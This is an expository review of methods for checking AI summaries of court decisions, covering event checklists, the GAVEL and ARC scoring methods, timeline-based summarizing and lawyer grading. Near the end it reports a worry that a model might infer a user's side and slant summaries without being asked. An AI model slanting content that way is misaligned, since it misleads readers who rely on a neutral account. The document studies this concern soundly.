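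Evaluators of other legal work already use rules like these. The legal AI company Harvey has published a benchmark with more than 1,200 tasks and over 75,000 expert-written criteria, and a task counts as done only if the work meets all of its criteria. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) explains that a memo on a company purchase that catches eight of ten serious risks isn't 80% useful, since a single missed issue could wreck the deal or cause trouble after it closes. The version in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* also gives no credit to work with a material false statement, even if it meets every criterion.

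The list of required events should be short, because the longer it is, the more likely a summary is to miss at least one. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), another version of the same benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but completed 27.1% of the tasks. One of Harvey's tasks has 57 criteria. If a summarizer included each required event 96.3% of the time, and its misses were independent, it would include every event on a list of four 86% of the time and every event on a list of 57 12% of the time.

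Someone should also check the requirements themselves. Harvey had to remove 17 criteria from its private tasks because no answer could meet them.

Graders need a written rule for importance, like the one above for the weights. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same details without such a rule, agreement (kappa) was only 0.18, compared with 0.66 in a second test with a written rule. The second test used a different pair of models and more details, so the rule may not explain the whole improvement.

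### Deciding whether an event is there

Checking the summary for each event on the list reveals omissions that the simplest method, matching sentence by sentence, can miss. *Query-Focused Event Summarization* (2026) treats each sentence as one event and has a language model compare every sentence of the generated summary with every sentence of the reference. This is too coarse for court decisions, where one sentence can describe several events. "Harlow sued in January 2021 and amended the complaint in April" contains two, and a summary that leaves out the amendment can still match on the lawsuit.

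A summary may only imply an event. "The appeal court held that the amended complaint was in time" implies an amendment but doesn't specify when Harlow made it or what it changed. An evaluator might give half credit for this, or none if the event is required, but should decide which before grading starts. Model graders handle such cases poorly. When Fox and colleagues tested eight of them on notes with a fact removed, the best did no better than chance if the note still mentioned that fact elsewhere.

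*COVERAGE-TRACE* proposes replacing one fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measuring how the probability a language model assigns to the summary changes, instead of comparing texts. For Harlow, the evaluator might change the amendment in the opinion into a request for more time. The summary's probability should change a lot if it reports the amendment and hardly at all if it omits it. The evaluator needs a model that provides token probabilities, which rules out some commercial models.

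### How GAVEL scores a summary

GAVEL, the benchmark by Dou and colleagues, scores summaries of whole case records against human-written ones. It uses a version of Ruan and colleagues' 26-item checklist. About ten of the items are events or groups of events, including important filings, court rulings, trials, appeals and settlement dates. The scoring has four parts:

1. *Extraction.* A model goes through both summaries and pulls out the values for each item, quoting the words that support them. An item such as court rulings can have many values.
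2. *Comparison.* If an item has one value, such as the filing date, a model decides whether the two summaries' values are equal, different, or one contains the other. If an item has a list of values, the model pairs up those that mean the same.
3. *Facts outside the checklist.* A model splits the text that no item covers into atomic facts, which get a separate score.
4. *Style.* A model rates how similar the two summaries are in jargon, order, sentence structure, layout and citations, each on a scale of 1 to 5.

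Listing the values separately allows partial credit. Suppose the reference lists the dismissal and the reversal under court rulings, and a generated summary includes only the reversal. Precision for that item is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Under Ruan and colleagues' all-or-nothing rule, recall for the item would be zero.

The combined score is:

α × [(1 − r) × checklist score + r × score for other facts] + (1 − α) × style score

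Here r is the share of the summary that falls outside the checklist, and α is the weight of content relative to style. Dou and colleagues use a baseline α of 0.9. If a fifth of a summary is outside the checklist, and it scores 60 out of 100 for the checklist content, 40 for the other content and 70 for style, the combined score is 0.9 × (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40) + 0.1 × 70, or 57.4. The choice of α has little effect on the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first at every value they tried from 0.25 upwards.

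The checklist suits civil rights lawsuits in general, but no item clearly covers Harlow's amendment. The item for important filings covers significant motions, and the definition of court rulings explicitly excludes amended complaints. The amendment might still appear among the facts outside the checklist, but as one of many. An evaluator who uses a fixed checklist should therefore add the events that a summary of the particular case must include.

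### What GAVEL found

Dou and colleagues tested 12 models on 100 case records from 2025, ranging from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. They told the models what to cover by defining all 26 items in the prompt, and asked them not to write too much.

The table gives checklist results out of 100 for eight of the models. The human-written summaries average 885 words.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Recall, shortest records | Recall, longest records | Average words |
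|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1 | 66.6 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 47.9 | 476 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.9 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 64.6 | 50.7 | 559 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3 | 63.6 | 53.5 | 63.3 | 41.9 | 695 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55.3 | 62.4 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 41.9 | 586 |
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 58.1 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 943 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.8 | 63.3 | 49.4 | 57.5 | 39.8 | 712 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 52.8 | 61.5 | 49.2 | 58.9 | 37.2 | 391 |
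| Gemma3 27B | 45.8 | 64.7 | 37.8 | 50.2 | 24.1 | 270 |

Scores varied widely by item. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 for filing dates and 0.80 for judges' names, but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on three settlement items. The five best models scored around 0.4 to 0.5 on court rulings, which have many values scattered across the record.

Settlements are rare and usually come near the end of a record, while the parties' names recur throughout. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so the settlement scores are rough. Still, a missing settlement is among the most serious omissions, because the reader will think the dispute is still going on.

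Every model's recall fell on longer records, partly because the human-written summaries grew from an average of 470 words for the shortest records to 1,339 for the longest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's grew only from 405 to 560. A 560-word summary can't contain everything in one more than twice as long. Some models also couldn't take in the longest records at once. The Claude models, for example, were limited to 200,000 tokens and Gemma3 to 128,000. These limits can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro could take in a million tokens and its recall still fell by almost 16 points.

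### Do models omit more than they invent?

Dou and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to omit key information than to invent it, because precision is consistently higher than recall. In their own results, though, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both have higher recall than precision.

GAVEL measures precision against the reference summary, so a true detail that the human writer left out lowers precision as much as an invented one. In a federal suit over Idaho's abortion law, for example, a model extracted a settlement term under which each side pays its own legal fees. The comparison labelled this term a hallucination because the human-written summary has no settlement terms. But the term may well be real, because the two sides had jointly agreed to dismiss the case, and agreements of that kind often include such a term.

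GPT-5's scores suggest that summaries often lose precision for including true details that the human-written summaries leave out. Its precision was 46.8 on the shortest records and 63.1 on the longest. This is probably because its summaries of the shortest records were about twice as long as the human-written ones, so many true details had nothing to match. For the longest records, the human-written summaries were longer than GPT-5's. It seems much less likely that GPT-5 invents less when it has ten times as much to read.

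Precision still gives a rough upper limit on invention. About 33% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's values had no match in the reference, so it invented at most that share if the matching and the reference are right. It missed about 45% of the reference's values, though for some of those it gave a wrong value rather than omitting one. Omission is therefore probably the bigger problem for Gemini 2.5 Pro and most of the other models. GPT-5 missed 42% of the reference's values, and 45% of its own had no match, so the scores don't show which problem is bigger.

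Measuring invention takes another step, which is to look up each unmatched value in the case record.

### Results for newer models

All 12 of these models date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published GAVEL scores for the models of 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from Harvey's benchmark, which covers legal work in general. Artificial Analysis reports both how many criteria a model's work met and how many material false statements it contained, after checking the work against the source documents. Here are some of its results, with each model at its highest effort setting:

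| Model | Release | Criteria met | Material false statements per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Muse Wonder Full | October 2026 | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 91.0% | 0.75 |

On a task with 57 criteria, GPT-6.2 Astra would fail about three or four, and it makes a material false statement in at most about one task in 17. This fits the view that models omit more than they invent, although work can also fail a criterion by getting something wrong. Muse Spark 1.3 would fail only two or three criteria but makes nearly two material false statements per task. Of the 15 leading entries, it met the most criteria and made the most false statements, so a test of coverage alone would have ranked it first.

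These models are much better than those of 2025 at legal work in general, and they probably omit less from summaries too, though how much less is unknown.

### How far to trust GAVEL's graders

Dou and colleagues used 160 hours of human work to test the grading models. Four US undergraduates who had a basic familiarity with legal cases extracted checklist values, compared pairs of values and rated style. The table compares five models with the students.

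| Grading task | Measure | Best model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting checklist values | Checklist score out of 100 | 72.2 (GPT-5) | 72.2 |
| Comparing single values | Accuracy | 0.74 (Gemma3 27B) | 0.57 |
| Matching lists of values | F1 | 0.85 (Qwen3 30B-A3B) | 0.85 |
| Extracting facts outside the checklist | F1 | 0.70 (Qwen3 32B) | 0.66 |
| Rating style | Kappa | 0.16 (GPT-oss 20B) | 0.12 |

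The models did best at matching lists of values. They did about as well as the students, whose matches agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.82. This matters most for events, because rulings and filings come in lists.

Extraction is weaker, with GPT-5 scoring 72.2 for agreement, compared with 83.6 between students who independently extracted values from the same summaries. If the grader misses a ruling that is in the generated summary, GAVEL records an omission that didn't happen. GPT-5's score may also be too high, because the students started from GPT-5's extractions and corrected them, and people tend to leave borderline choices alone.

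The comparison of single values uses only 50 pairs, and the students agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.57). The style ratings are barely better than chance, which is a good reason to ignore that part of the score.

None of the students were lawyers. Using non-lawyers is reasonable for finding a filing date in a summary written for the public, but the tests don't show whether a lawyer would consider the missing events important.

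### Building the checklist from the record

A human-written summary isn't always available, so Dou and colleagues also tested three ways of filling in the checklist directly from the documents:

- *Whole record.* GPT-4.1 reads everything at once and answers one item at a time.
- *Chunks.* A model reads 16,000 tokens at a time and updates its list of values after each chunk.
- *Agent.* A model decides for itself which documents to open or search, and records each value with a quotation and its location. The best version used 26 agents, one per item.

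The agents can't mark an item as "not applicable" just because they failed to find a value. They need evidence that it doesn't apply, such as a final dismissal that rules out a settlement. The same rule would help human checkers.

Reading in chunks had on average 28.2 points higher recall than the summaries by the five best commercial models, and 36.6 points higher recall for settlements. This comparison favours chunks because a filled-in checklist has no length limit, unlike a summary. Still, it shows that much of the information missing from the summaries could be found in the source documents.

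The drawback is a lot of wrong values. Dou and colleagues compared the three methods on 40 cases, using checklists the students had extracted from human-written summaries. These checklists had values for 651 items and none for the other 389.

| Method | Checklist score | Items filled in that the students left blank | Items left blank that the students filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record, GPT-4.1 | 46.9 | 107 of 389 | 49 of 651 |
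| 26 agents, Qwen3 30B-A3B | 43.5 | 102 of 389 | 39 of 651 |
| Chunks, Qwen3 30B-A3B | 38.8 | 188 of 389 | 15 of 651 |

Reading in chunks left the fewest gaps but filled in almost half of the items that should have been blank. According to Dou and colleagues, a wrong value from one chunk tends to remain through later updates. Some of the extra values may be true details that the human-written summary omitted, as in the Idaho case, but this possibility applies to all three methods.

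The agents used 36% fewer tokens than GPT-4.1 and 59% fewer than reading in chunks with the same model, but none of these checklists is accurate enough to be the standard by itself. A sensible approach would be to have a model read the record in chunks, which misses the fewest events, and have a person check each event against its quotation before adding it to the list.

### Writing the summary from a list of events

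A list of events might also help prevent omissions if the summarizer works from it instead of the full text. In *LexChronos*, Tummepalli and Anish (2026) tried this with judgments in the style of the Supreme Court of India. Each event in their timelines has a date, a description, the judges involved and any precedents cited.

Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each summarized 200 judgments twice, once from the text and once from the timeline. GPT-4 then read each judgment with both summaries and chose the better one. It chose the summary made from the timeline in 150 of 200 cases (75%) for Gemma and 145 (72.5%) for Llama.

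This is weak evidence about real court decisions, mainly because the judgments were synthetic. GPT-4 or DeepSeek-R1 first invented a timeline and then wrote a judgment from it, so the timeline was complete by construction. In a real case, someone has to extract the timeline from the judgment and may miss events. The judgments were also short, which left a summarizer much less to overlook. Those by DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 1,000 words and those by GPT-4 about 550, whereas the US Supreme Court opinions in Heddaya and colleagues' collection average more than 4,000.

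The grading has problems too. GPT-4 was the only grader, and it had written half of the judgments. Tummepalli and Anish left out human graders because earlier research had found that GPT-4's preferences agree well with people's. The eight grading criteria include conciseness, a streamlined narrative and chronological order, qualities that a summary made from a timeline will naturally have. None of the criteria covers whether the summary includes every important event.

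Tummepalli and Anish built a timeline extraction system in which one small model proposes events and another criticizes them until the scores stop improving. The extracted timelines reached a BERTScore F1 of 0.875 against the original ones. BERTScore can be nearly perfect even when a month is wrong, so this result doesn't establish that the dates were right. The summarization test used the original timelines, so it doesn't show how good summaries would be with the extracted ones.

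Anyone who writes summaries from a list of events should check them against a separately made list. If they use the same list for both, any event missing from it will also be missing from the summary, and the check will still show full recall.

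## Checking coverage of issues, reasons and conclusions

A summary can include every event in Harlow's case and still leave readers unsure why Harlow won. To check the legal argument, evaluators need a separate list of the question the court answered, its answer and its reasons.

### Issues, reasons and conclusions

The usual scheme, which *ArgLegalSumm* (2022) follows, sorts sentences by their role in the argument: issue, reason or conclusion. In one Canadian traffic case, two drivers claimed damages from each other (the issue). The court put 90% of the fault on the plaintiff and 10% on the defendant (the conclusion), because the plaintiff should have done more to avoid the accident (the reason).

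One judgment can decide several issues, each with its own reasons and conclusion. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) point out that an Italian tax court may first decide whether an appeal is admissible, then who is right about the tax, and then who pays the costs. They use a language model to divide each judgment into issues. For each issue, the model writes a question beginning with "whether" and lists the relevant facts, the legal sources, the judge's reasoning and the outcome, including which side it favours.

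That layout would also suit a checker's list. A taxpayer can win on admissibility and lose on the tax, so "the court ruled for the taxpayer" may be true of one issue and false of the other. In the labelled CanLII cases that researchers use for this work, annotators marked each sentence's role, but not which reason supports which conclusion. A score based only on those labels can miss the error when a summary gives the reason for the costs order as the reason for the main ruling.

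### Who holds each view

An opinion reports the parties' arguments and the lower court's views as well as the court's own holdings, sometimes in consecutive sentences. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, reprint a Swiss example along with several summaries of it. The authorities had deported a man whose residence permit had expired, and a district office later sentenced him to 30 days in prison. It published the order in the official gazette. When he came back in 2011, after the deadline for objecting, he asked for a new one. The law allowed this only if he was in no way to blame for missing it. The Federal Supreme Court's opinion sets out three views in turn:

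- The lower court thought he should have expected a conviction, since officials had questioned him and he had a previous one. It was up to him to leave an address.
- The man argued that he had felt innocent because he couldn't leave the country without a passport, and that nobody had handed him an order.
- The Supreme Court held that his past experience should have led him to expect some kind of decision, and that a careful person would have done something to find out about it.

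Two AI summaries of this opinion mix up which court said what. The one by OpenAI's o1 presents the lower court's point about leaving an address as the Supreme Court's own reasoning. The one by Llama 3.3 70B attributes the Supreme Court's point about past experience to the lower court. Neither error changes the result, and the Supreme Court did approve the lower court's assessment overall. But a lawyer relying on o1's summary might cite the Supreme Court for something that only the lower court said.

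The same thing could happen in Harlow's case:

| In the opinion | In a faulty summary | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Freight argued that it never knew of the suit | "Freight never knew of the suit" | A party's rejected argument has become a fact |
| The trial court held that the claim was late | "The court held that the claim was late" | The reader can't tell which court |
| The appeal court held that Freight knew of the suit | "Harlow argued that Freight knew of the suit" | A holding has become a mere argument |

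Every entry on the checker's list should therefore include who holds the view and whether the deciding court accepted it.

### How ARC works

Mohamed Elaraby and Diane Litman developed a method for scoring coverage of argument roles, which they describe in *ARC* (the name stands for Argument Representation Coverage). It has five steps:

1. Selection: take the passages in the reference summary that annotators labelled as an issue, a reason or a conclusion.
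2. Splitting: GPT-4o splits each passage into atomic facts.
3. Filtering: a model removes any "fact" that doesn't follow from the passage. From a sentence about a father who wanted the mother held in contempt for denying him access to their child, GPT-4o had extracted the claim that the father applied for denial of access. The filter removed it.
4. Grading: a model grader reads each fact together with the generated summary, writes a short explanation, and labels the fact as supported, missing or not factual. The last label means that the summary contradicts or misrepresents the fact.
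5. Scoring: compute a score for each passage, then average them.

The formulas are:

- role score = facts from the passage that the summary covers ÷ all facts from the passage
- ARC score = sum of the role scores ÷ number of labelled passages

If the reference summary has two separate reasons, each gets its own role score.

Suppose a generated summary of Harlow's case reads as follows:

> The appeal court had to decide whether Harlow's amended complaint counted as filed on 14 January 2021, the date of the original. It held that the amendment was in time because Dunmore Freight knew of the suit, and it reversed the dismissal.

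The reference summary has one issue, two reasons and one conclusion, which split into ten facts.

| Role | Atomic fact | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The question is whether the amendment counts as filed on the original date | Yes |
| Issue | The original date is 14 January 2021 | Yes |
| First reason | Freight knew of the suit | Yes |
| First reason | Freight knew of it before the limit expired | No |
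| Second reason | Harlow first named Dunmore Holdings | No |
| Second reason | Harlow meant to sue Dunmore Freight | No |
| Second reason | Naming Holdings was a mistake | No |
| Second reason | The mistake was about the defendant's identity | No |
| Conclusion | The amendment was in time | Yes |
| Conclusion | The appeal court reversed the dismissal | Yes |

The role scores are 2/2, 1/2, 0/4 and 2/2, so the ARC score is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4, or 0.625. But the summary covers only five of the ten facts, a pooled share of 0.50.

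The scores differ because ARC gives each passage the same weight, however many facts it contains. The second reason has four of the ten facts, so it makes up 40% of the pooled share but only 25% of the ARC score. Equal weighting stops one long, detailed reason from dominating, but it makes the score depend on how the reference's writer arranged the text. If the two reasons had formed one labelled passage, that passage would score 1/6 and the ARC score would rise to 0.72, even with the same generated summary and the same ten facts.

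Neither number shows the main problem, which is that the court relied on both reasons and the summary misses the second. Someone who reads this summary will think that a late amendment counts as timely whenever the new defendant knew of the suit. The zero for the second reason shows the omission, so a checker should look at the individual role scores before the average.

The labels matter too, because ARC gives both a missing fact and a false one a score of zero. If the summary had left out the conclusion, its ARC score would be 0.375. The score would be the same if the summary had wrongly stated that the appeal court ruled the amendment late and upheld the dismissal, which is a much worse error.

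### When the grader credits the wrong speaker

ARC's grader checks whether the summary supports a fact, but its instructions don't mention who holds a view. The atomic facts often leave this out as well.

In the worked example in *ARC*, a summary gets credit for a fact it doesn't state. The case concerns a search warrant, and the judge asked whether there were "reasonable grounds" for issuing it. One of the facts is that the test involved reasonable grounds. The summary uses those words only in reporting the applicants' argument that the warrant lacked such grounds, and it never mentions the test.

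*Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers (Elaraby, Elhady and Litman, 2026), gives a longer example. A Nova Scotia court gave a mother custody of two children, partly because she had been their main caretaker and the father seemed unable to put their needs first. A summary by a very small model gets credit for six of 13 facts and an ARC score of 0.45. But five of the six credits are based on passages about the mother's testimony or worries. For instance, the grader treats her testimony that she is the primary caregiver as covering the court's decision to place the children in her primary care. Without those five credits, the score would be 0.125.

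These two examples don't establish how often this happens. A sensible precaution is to name the speaker in every fact ("The court found that the mother had been the main caretaker") and tell the grader to mark the fact as missing if the summary attributes it only to a party.

### Comparing ARC with two legal experts

The test of whether ARC agrees with lawyers uses grades from an earlier study, *Adding Argumentation into Human Evaluation of Long Document Abstractive Summarization* (2024), by Elaraby, Xu and colleagues. Two legal experts independently graded 90 summaries of legal opinions. The guidelines told them to compare each summary with the highlighted arguments in the reference summary, using a four-point scale:

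| Grade | Arguments covered | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The summary covers no highlighted arguments, or covers them only inadequately |
| 2 | Few | It adequately covers a limited number |
| 3 | Most | It adequately covers most |
| 4 | All | It adequately covers all |

The experts' agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.46. This version of kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. For the test of ARC, the researchers dropped the three summaries on which the experts differed by more than one point. Kappa for the other 87 was 0.605. Dropping the three is understandable, but it removes some of the summaries that were hardest to grade.

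The table gives the correlation between several automatic scores and the experts' grades. SummaC is an older program that checks whether one text follows from another.

| Method | First expert | Second expert | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, graded by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.653 | 0.519 | 0.638 |
| ARC, graded by GPT-4o | 0.607 | 0.482 | 0.593 |
| Min and colleagues' atomic-fact method, adapted | 0.511 | 0.460 | 0.549 |
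| ROUGE-1 | 0.520 | 0.456 | 0.539 |
| SummaC, sentence by sentence | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0.537 |
| BERTScore | 0.409 | 0.398 | 0.517 |

ARC has the highest correlation, at 0.593, which *ARC* presents as evidence that it is the better measure. Its lead over ROUGE-1, which only counts shared words, is small. With 87 summaries, the 95% confidence interval for ARC's correlation runs from roughly 0.44 to 0.71, and ROUGE-1's 0.539 is well inside it. *ARC* reports that each correlation differs significantly from zero, but not that ARC's differs significantly from ROUGE-1's. For the second expert alone, SummaC did better than ARC with GPT-4o as the grader.

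The human labels also helped ROUGE-1. The researchers compared each generated summary with only the labelled arguments, whereas ROUGE usually uses the whole reference summary. Some of the benefit of argument roles may therefore come from the labels, whatever method does the matching.

The stronger argument for ARC is that it lists missing and misreported facts by role. Someone correcting a summary can use that list, but not a ROUGE-1 score of 0.45. However, the experts graded whole summaries, so their grades don't measure how often the individual labels in the list are right.

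The researchers also tried eight different graders. Seven had correlations between 0.58 and 0.64, which are too close to rank with 87 summaries. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, reached 0.610, slightly above GPT-4o. The eighth grader, Qwen-2.5-7B, was clearly lower, at 0.480.

Graders that correlate about equally well with experts can still differ in strictness. On the same 100 cases, GPT-4o gave Llama 3.2 1B's summaries an average ARC score of 0.451, and the DeepSeek model gave them 0.530. The two graders ranked the summarizers in almost the same order, so either can be used to compare summarizers, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing which grader produced it.

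### What small models leave out

Elaraby and Litman used ARC to score eight models on 1,049 Canadian cases. The opinions average 4,382 words and the reference summaries 273. Since sentences with an argument role are rare in the opinions but make up most of the reference summaries, a summarizer has to find a few important sentences among many. The prompt asked for a summary of the same length as the reference and did not mention arguments.

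The error columns in the table show the share of all facts that the grader, the DeepSeek model, marked as missing or not factual.

| Summarizer | ARC score | Missing | Not factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written reference | 0.982 | – | – |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.725 | 27.8% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.722 | 28.7% | 3.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.710 | 29.5% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.678 | 33.1% | 3.3% |
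| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.639 | 36.5% | 4.2% |
| Mistral 8B | 0.608 | 40.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.545 | 45.1% | 5.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.539 | 46.9% | 4.9% |

The reference summary scored 0.982 against facts taken from that same summary. It should score 1, so the shortfall reflects mistakes in splitting the summary into facts and in grading. The score therefore doesn't measure how well people summarize. A second lawyer's summary of the same case would probably score much lower, because lawyers don't all choose the same points.

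Results for scientific articles support this. Elaraby and Litman also scored summaries of 40 computer graphics papers, using facts from sentences in the papers that readers had rated very relevant. Human-written summaries scored only 0.81 to 0.84, depending on the grader, and the best model scored 0.80 or 0.81. The researchers attribute the larger gap in law to arguments being spread thinly through opinions. That may well explain part of the gap, but the human-written summaries also had an advantage only in the legal test.

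For every model, missing facts are about eight to eleven times as common as false ones, which fits what Dou and colleagues found for most models' summaries of case records.

**Roles.** Models cover conclusions best. These are the average role scores, as percentages, for five of the models on 100 of the cases, with GPT-4o as the grader:

| Summarizer | Conclusions | Issues | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
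| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81% | 70% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 58% | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 79% | 60% | 69% |
| Mistral 8B | 75% | 54% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53% | 50% | 43% |

A reader of these summaries would usually learn who won, but would often miss the legal question or the court's reasons. Length may partly explain this, since "Appeal dismissed" is easier to cover than a paragraph of reasoning. When the researchers compared only passages of similar length, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 68% for conclusions, 66% for issues and 50% for reasons. Llama 3.2 1B, however, covered conclusions worse than issues or reasons.

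**Position.** The researchers traced each summary back to its likely source by adding sentences from the opinion, one at a time, until the ROUGE-1 score stopped rising. The models drew mostly on the beginning and the end of the opinion, while the human writers had no such pattern. Summaries also tended to score lower when the important arguments came later, but the correlations were weak, between −0.14 and −0.21 across the 1,049 cases. (A single correlation is a poor way to measure neglect of the middle, because it can only detect a steady rise or fall.)

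Where a passage appears in an opinion doesn't fully explain how well the models cover it. Issues tend to appear near the beginning and conclusions near the end, so the models should find both easily, yet they cover issues much less well than conclusions. Someone with limited time to check a summary should probably start with the reasons in the middle of the opinion.

### Newer models and better prompts

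All eight models date from 2024, and the largest has 14 billion parameters, which is small. In August 2026, Elaraby and colleagues tested slightly newer models on the same 1,049 cases and reported ARC scores of 0.742 for GPT-5-mini and 0.738 for Qwen3-14B. The strongest models of late 2026 are much larger and would probably do better.

Differences of a few hundredths between the papers may come from the setup, so the rise from 0.725 to 0.742 is not reliable evidence of progress. Two of the older models appear in both papers, and their ranking reversed. Qwen-2.5-3B fell from 0.710 to 0.680, while Llama 3.2 3B rose from 0.639 to 0.691.

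False facts are also more common in the newer results. For Qwen3-8B without extra training, the grader marked 30.0% of facts as missing and 11.9% as false, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Omission is still the bigger problem, but by much less than in the first study. The models are different and the grading may be too, so the cause of the change isn't clear.

Just telling a model to focus on the key arguments has little effect. In the first study, this instruction raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 0.676 to 0.703 but slightly lowered the scores of both Llama models tested. A more specific prompt works better. Elaraby and colleagues had models list every issue with its reasoning and conclusion, starting with the most decisive, before writing the summary. This raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.658 to 0.698.

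Training the same model on 1,000 summaries by Qwen3-14B raised its score to about 0.78. Training it on 1,000 human-written summaries lowered its score to 0.526, possibly because their style was too unfamiliar to learn from so few examples. Some of the resulting failures would be easy to miss. One model trained this way wrote a fluent, well-formed 265-word summary that scored zero. According to the researchers, such summaries may focus on procedural background or one party's allegations and omit what the court decided.

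### Reasons the court never gave

ARC only checks whether a summary contains the facts it should, so it can't detect invented content. Suppose the summary of Harlow's case said the amendment was in time "because Dunmore Freight knew of the suit and Harlow amended promptly". The ARC score would still be 0.625, even though the court never gave the second reason and readers might conclude that a slower plaintiff would lose.

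Elaraby and Litman calculated a kind of precision for 100 summaries, dividing the number of important facts covered by the number of facts in the generated summary. The models rank somewhat differently on precision than on recall. Qwen-2.5-7B is third of the eight models on recall but fifth on precision, at 0.634, while Qwen-2.5-14B is first on both, with a precision of 0.877. This measures how focused a summary is on important facts but, like GAVEL's precision, it doesn't separate invented statements from true details that the reference summary omits.

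To find invented reasons, a checker has to start from the summary, find each of its reasons in the opinion, and confirm that the deciding court adopted it.

### Summaries written for one side

A reference summary isn't written for a particular client, but many readers represent one. A defence lawyer and a prosecutor may want different things from the same judgment, and each can ask a model for a summary that suits them. Cho and colleagues studied how such requests affect the facts and reasoning in the summary.

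In one study, OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarized 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal law and half in private law. Each model summarized every decision four times, once with each prompt, for a total of 1,600 summaries. One prompt gave the model no role. The other three gave it the role of judge, prosecutor or defence lawyer in criminal cases, and of judge or lawyer for either side in private-law cases. The judge's prompt required impartiality, and the prosecutor's required attention to evidence on both sides. The lawyers' prompts asked for arguments and facts that would help the client, and for replies to likely counterarguments.

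The measurement had four steps:

1. A model extracted the relevant facts from the opinion and, separately, the legal reasoning.
2. A model labelled each item as favourable, unfavourable or neutral, from the defence's side in criminal cases and the plaintiff's in private ones.
3. A model checked whether each summary included each item.
4. The researchers computed the share of items included, and a favourability score: the share of favourable items included minus the share of unfavourable ones.

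Summaries written for lawyers included fewer of the facts than those written for a judge or with no role specified, even though they weren't shorter. In criminal cases, o1's summaries for the defence averaged 670 words, twice as long as those with no role specified. Some of the extra text was probably argument that isn't in the opinion, since the share of a summary's words that also appear in the opinion fell from 81% to 64%. The share of reasoning included varied by model, with no consistent order across the roles.

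The table gives favourability scores for criminal cases, in percentage points, with two models doing the labelling. A positive score means the defence is favoured. Swissblawg is a law blog with expert-written summaries.

| Summary | Facts, GPT-4o | Facts, DeepSeek | Reasoning, GPT-4o | Reasoning, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.7 | 4.8 | −4.4 | −6.1 |
| Judge | 2.6 | 3.0 | −7.1 | −9.7 |
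| Prosecutor | 0.1 | 1.9 | −9.3 | −10.5 |
| Defence lawyer | 1.2 | 4.1 | −2.5 | −3.6 |
| Swissblawg | 1.2 | 4.1 | −3.7 | −6.2 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that models select content to suit the assigned role, as human advocates do. Their results for facts support this only weakly. Summaries written in the defence role favoured the defence by only one or two points more than those written in the prosecutor role, and summaries written with no role favoured it most. The difference for reasoning was larger, at about seven points with either model, but no bigger than the variation between different combinations of models. The results were weaker still in private law, where the two labelling models often disagreed about which side a summary favoured.

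Human readers saw a much stronger effect. Three people with Swiss legal training read 90 summaries of ten cases. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. Perhaps they were responding to order, emphasis and the replies to counterarguments, none of which affects a score based on what is included. The sample was small, with only five criminal cases. The readers' agreement on favourability was moderate for criminal cases (kappa 0.47) and lower for private-law cases (0.28). Agreement on how fully the summaries covered facts and reasoning was 0.61 and 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but both confidence intervals extend below zero.

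The models had also been told to help a client, so a one-sided summary was partly in line with their instructions. The researchers worry more that a model could infer a user's role from earlier conversations and slant its summaries without being asked. This experiment didn't test that possibility.

The reasoning score is also limited because the extracted reasoning includes the parties' arguments as well as the court's. A summary for Freight's lawyer could get credit for including Freight's claim that it never knew of the suit and the trial court's view that Harlow was late, even if it left out why the appeal court disagreed. Scoring the deciding court's reasons separately would reveal that omission.

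## Having lawyers grade the summaries

It takes legal knowledge to tell whether a summary gives the court's reasons or only one side's arguments, so researchers usually treat lawyers' grades as the standard that automatic methods should match. But lawyers often disagree about the same summary, even about whether it contains a legal error. Their grades are only useful if the grading questions are clear enough for two lawyers to give the same answer.

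### Setting up the grading

A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Choose graders who know the relevant area of law.
2. Hide who or what wrote each summary, and shuffle the order.
3. Write a rubric with one question per dimension.
4. Train the graders on examples that aren't part of the test.
5. Have at least two people grade each summary independently.
6. Settle the disagreements, but keep the original grades.

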